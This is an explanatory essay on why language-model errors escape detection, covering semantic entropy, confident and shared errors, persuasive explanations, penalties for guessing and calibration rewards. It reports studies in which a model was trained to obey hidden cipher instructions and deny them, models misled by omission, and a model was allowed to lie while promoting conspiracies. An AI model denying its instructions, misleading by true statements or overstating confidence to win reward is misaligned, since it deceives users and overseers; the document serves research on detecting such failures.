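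A model can also hold a wrong belief that fits its other beliefs, even if hardly anyone else shares it. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each. That would give 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 edges, which is correct, so a question about edges would have seemed to confirm the answer. A question about faces might have exposed the error, because a solid with 8 vertices and 12 edges has 6 faces and an octahedron has 8. Consistency and questioning are weak against such a belief unless the examiner happens to ask the right question. Looking up the number of vertices works much better, since any geometry reference gives it. The error passes every check only if the rater doesn't know the fact and no tool covers it.

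Other claims pass because nobody can yet check them. For example, in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. In one conversation, the model followed a coded instruction to arrange its answer as scrolling updates. In another, a user asked what the coded text meant, and the model replied that it wasn't aware of any secret constraint.

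The cipher is easy to break, but the researchers treated it as unreadable to represent knowledge that a model has and its overseers lack. A rater without the key can't verify the model's denial, even with tools, and the model had learned to give the same denial each time. Questioning worked better when the researchers asked the models, across this and four other settings, whether their own earlier statements were truthful. Given a random lie and a random honest statement, this method rated the lie as more suspicious 82% of the time, and their best method did so 88% of the time. But the models had learned to lie without learning to defend their lies in other conversations, and a reward for surviving questions could teach them to do that. The method also depends on the model representing its statement as false, so it can't reveal a sincere mistake about something nobody else can check.

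An answer may also mislead without containing a false statement. In one experiment described below, ChatGPT had to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. It correctly said that Voyager 2 flew past in 1989 and that people have proposed further missions, then concluded that more than one spacecraft must have visited. A hurried reader might have drawn that conclusion even if ChatGPT had left it out. In simulated experiments by Williams and colleagues, training taught a model to mislead by omitting the risks of dangerous choices.

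The true sentences agree with one another, and a rater or a search that checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. Cross-examination is the most promising of the four signals here, because an examiner can ask directly whether any other spacecraft went to Neptune. This works only if the examiner notices what the answer implies and the model answers honestly.

### Errors that a model makes with certainty

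Many methods for detecting false answers look for signs that the model is uncertain. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed one of the best known. (Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination.) The method samples ten answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If a share p of the probability falls in each group, the semantic entropy is

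−(the sum over groups of p · ln p)

The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when ten meanings are equally likely. In one of the researchers' examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one.

Semantic entropy rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Three other methods did so 69% or 70% of the time. One of them was a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers, which can in principle also learn to detect consistent errors. Because semantic entropy still beat it, the researchers infer that a large share of the models' errors were arbitrary. This gives some support to the hope behind the truth view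 that most errors are unstable, although the models included Llama 2 and others of that period.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, reasons in a systematically faulty way, or misleads people in pursuit of a reward. Ten answers that repeat the same falsehood have an entropy of 0, as do ten that repeat the truth.

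A model can be certain of a false answer even when it has learned the true one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They collected trivia questions and search queries that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with extra text in front. In one version, the user wrote like a child who needed help with a school project. The other version described two students taking a test and contained small spelling mistakes. When the model gave a wrong answer this time, they measured its certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy and the probability of the answer's first word or word piece.

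They chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell above it. For the basic version of Mistral, about 20% of wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9, so the later training seems to have made certainty a less reliable sign of a right answer.

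These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. For the basic Llama model on trivia questions, 27% of the confident errors found under either prompt appeared under both, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Methods that withhold uncertain answers missed many of the confident errors, and the method based on repeated sampling missed the most.

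Strictly, these errors aren't stable, because the model answers correctly when the question comes without the extra text. Comparing answers across different prompts should therefore expose them, even though repeated samples of one prompt often don't. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out questions on which the model takes a wrong answer to be true, so their 10% to 40%, which is a share of errors on questions the model can answer, doesn't measure how common fully stable errors are.

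Some newer detectors don't depend on the answering model's uncertainty. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to read only a question and an answer, and to score the answer on criteria such as factual accuracy and logic. It can correct a claim that Norway hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics because it has learned that Switzerland did. But the researchers trained it by comparing answers with human-verified reference answers. A detector that has learned the same misconception as the answering model will also give the false answer a good score.

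### Errors that different models share

A second model is most useful as a checker if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong.

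On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

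This might be because better models mainly get rid of their scattered mistakes, which leaves the remaining ones more alike. Part of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, and this happens more often among accurate models. The figures are therefore an imperfect measure of shared misconceptions, although faulty keys seem unlikely to explain all of a gap this wide.

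Either way, shared errors have a serious effect on grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. If a policy and its judge are both wrong on 100 questions and agree at the average rate of 60%, the judge will accept about 60 of the wrong answers instead of 33. It will also reject correct answers to any question it gets wrong itself. Judges in the study overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Training against such a judge would tend to pull a better-informed policy towards the judge's mistakes.

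More recent models still have the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models disagree, a developer without the answers has no general way to tell which one is right.

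### Explanations that convince people

Human judges may not catch the errors that models share, because a model can give them reasons to believe a falsehood. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims using Wikipedia, aiming to fool readers, and half were false. Some crowdworkers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, or both. Another group saw one ChatGPT argument for the claim and one against it.

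ChatGPT reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table gives the crowdworkers' accuracy on those claims and on the rest.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

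With the explanations, people needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they would have done better without it, and adding the passages didn't reliably fix this. Showing arguments for and against the claim, like a debate with one turn each, raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the explanation was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a baseball manager, ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT's argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, but its argument for it just restated the claim, and some readers believed it.

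When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (about 41% of cases). For example, one explanation described a claim as false and then gave facts that supported it. If a reward for consistency removes contradictions from a model's false explanations without making them true, people will lose the sign of error they relied on most.

The study is small, and ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which made more obvious mistakes than current models. Newer work suggests that better models haven't made truth much more persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed average belief substantially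 in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People trusted AI more after the model promoted the conspiracy. They also rated it as more informative and collaborative, so training on their ratings would have rewarded the falsehood.

Arguing against the conspiracy produced more large changes in belief than arguing for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. If models become much less able to promote a conspiracy when they must keep to the truth, checking individual claims removes much of the danger, even though it can't catch every answer that misleads with true statements.

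### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Since no check catches every error, developers could also reward models for showing how sure they are. Most current grading discourages this. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering, and none by saying "I don't know". Always answering therefore gives the best expected score, even when the model has only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday.

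Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some, but possibly less than for an answer that contains invented facts. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, and verifiable rewards in training often work the same way. Letting the model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

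The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · k

This is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set k / (1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adapt to it, and using it in the main tests rather than in separate hallucination tests. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy could then do well at every threshold.

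As with raters, the penalty works only if the grader catches enough wrong answers. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 90%, but the grader, like the examiner in the invented example, flags only 10% of stable errors. A stable error then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as admitting ignorance, so a model with any chance of being right gains by answering.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

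Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can state a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best on average by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is p, the expected reward works out to

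p² − (q − p)²

The best choice of q is therefore p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule would work. The logarithmic rule, also common, replaces the squared term with a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Under that rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, even when the model states the best confidence, 50%. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model would score higher by being wrong on purpose.

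Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
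|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term removed nearly all of the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, right-or-wrong training made calibration worse, while the new reward roughly halved the original model's calibration error. The remaining error was still large, averaging 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

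A well-calibrated model can also fail to pick out its errors. On the familiar questions, when a right answer was randomly paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence only about 69% of the time.

The reward also needs known answers, because someone has to supply c. If a developer used the examiner's verdict from the invented example as c, the model would learn to predict whether its answers will pass. It would state 95% confidence in right answers and 90% in stable errors, even though all of those errors are false. Training with an answer key can correct the misconceptions that the key covers. For others, the model needs some internal sign that distinguishes what it has learned wrongly from what it has learned correctly, and nobody has shown that such a sign always exists.

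### Reward models that favour confident answers

Ordinary RLHF may work against training for calibration, since a reward model learns from people who miss more errors in assertive answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model's scores averaged 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with words that express certainty, and −1.86 for statements with words that express doubt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain and doubtful statements would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, although average scores from one reward model are only a rough guide to real choices.

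The paper also looked at the human comparisons behind such models, and found that raters were biased against hedging rather than in favour of emphatic language. Words expressing certainty were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). A policy can therefore please such raters during training just by leaving out "I think" and "probably", without exaggerating any claims.

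*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added either a high or a low confidence score to the end of the same answer. Reward models consistently preferred the version with the high score, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Only the score differed, so this is clear evidence that reward models favour stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same in newer tests. Every reward model it examined preferred a wrong answer stated directly to one stated with uncertainty. When the correct answer was stated with uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

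A developer who combines a preference reward with a scoring rule could therefore cancel the scoring rule's benefit. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.09 by claiming to be certain. If the reward model adds more than 0.09 for sounding certain, measured on the same scale, overclaiming earns a higher total reward.

*One Bias After Another* also tested a way to correct reward models. It found the pattern of internal activity associated with expressed uncertainty and reduced that pattern's influence on the score. This significantly reduced the bias in every model tested. It also made the models generally favour hedged answers over direct ones, though how much depended on how uncertain the models really were. If that preference became too strong, a policy trained with these models would learn to hedge even on questions it can answer correctly.
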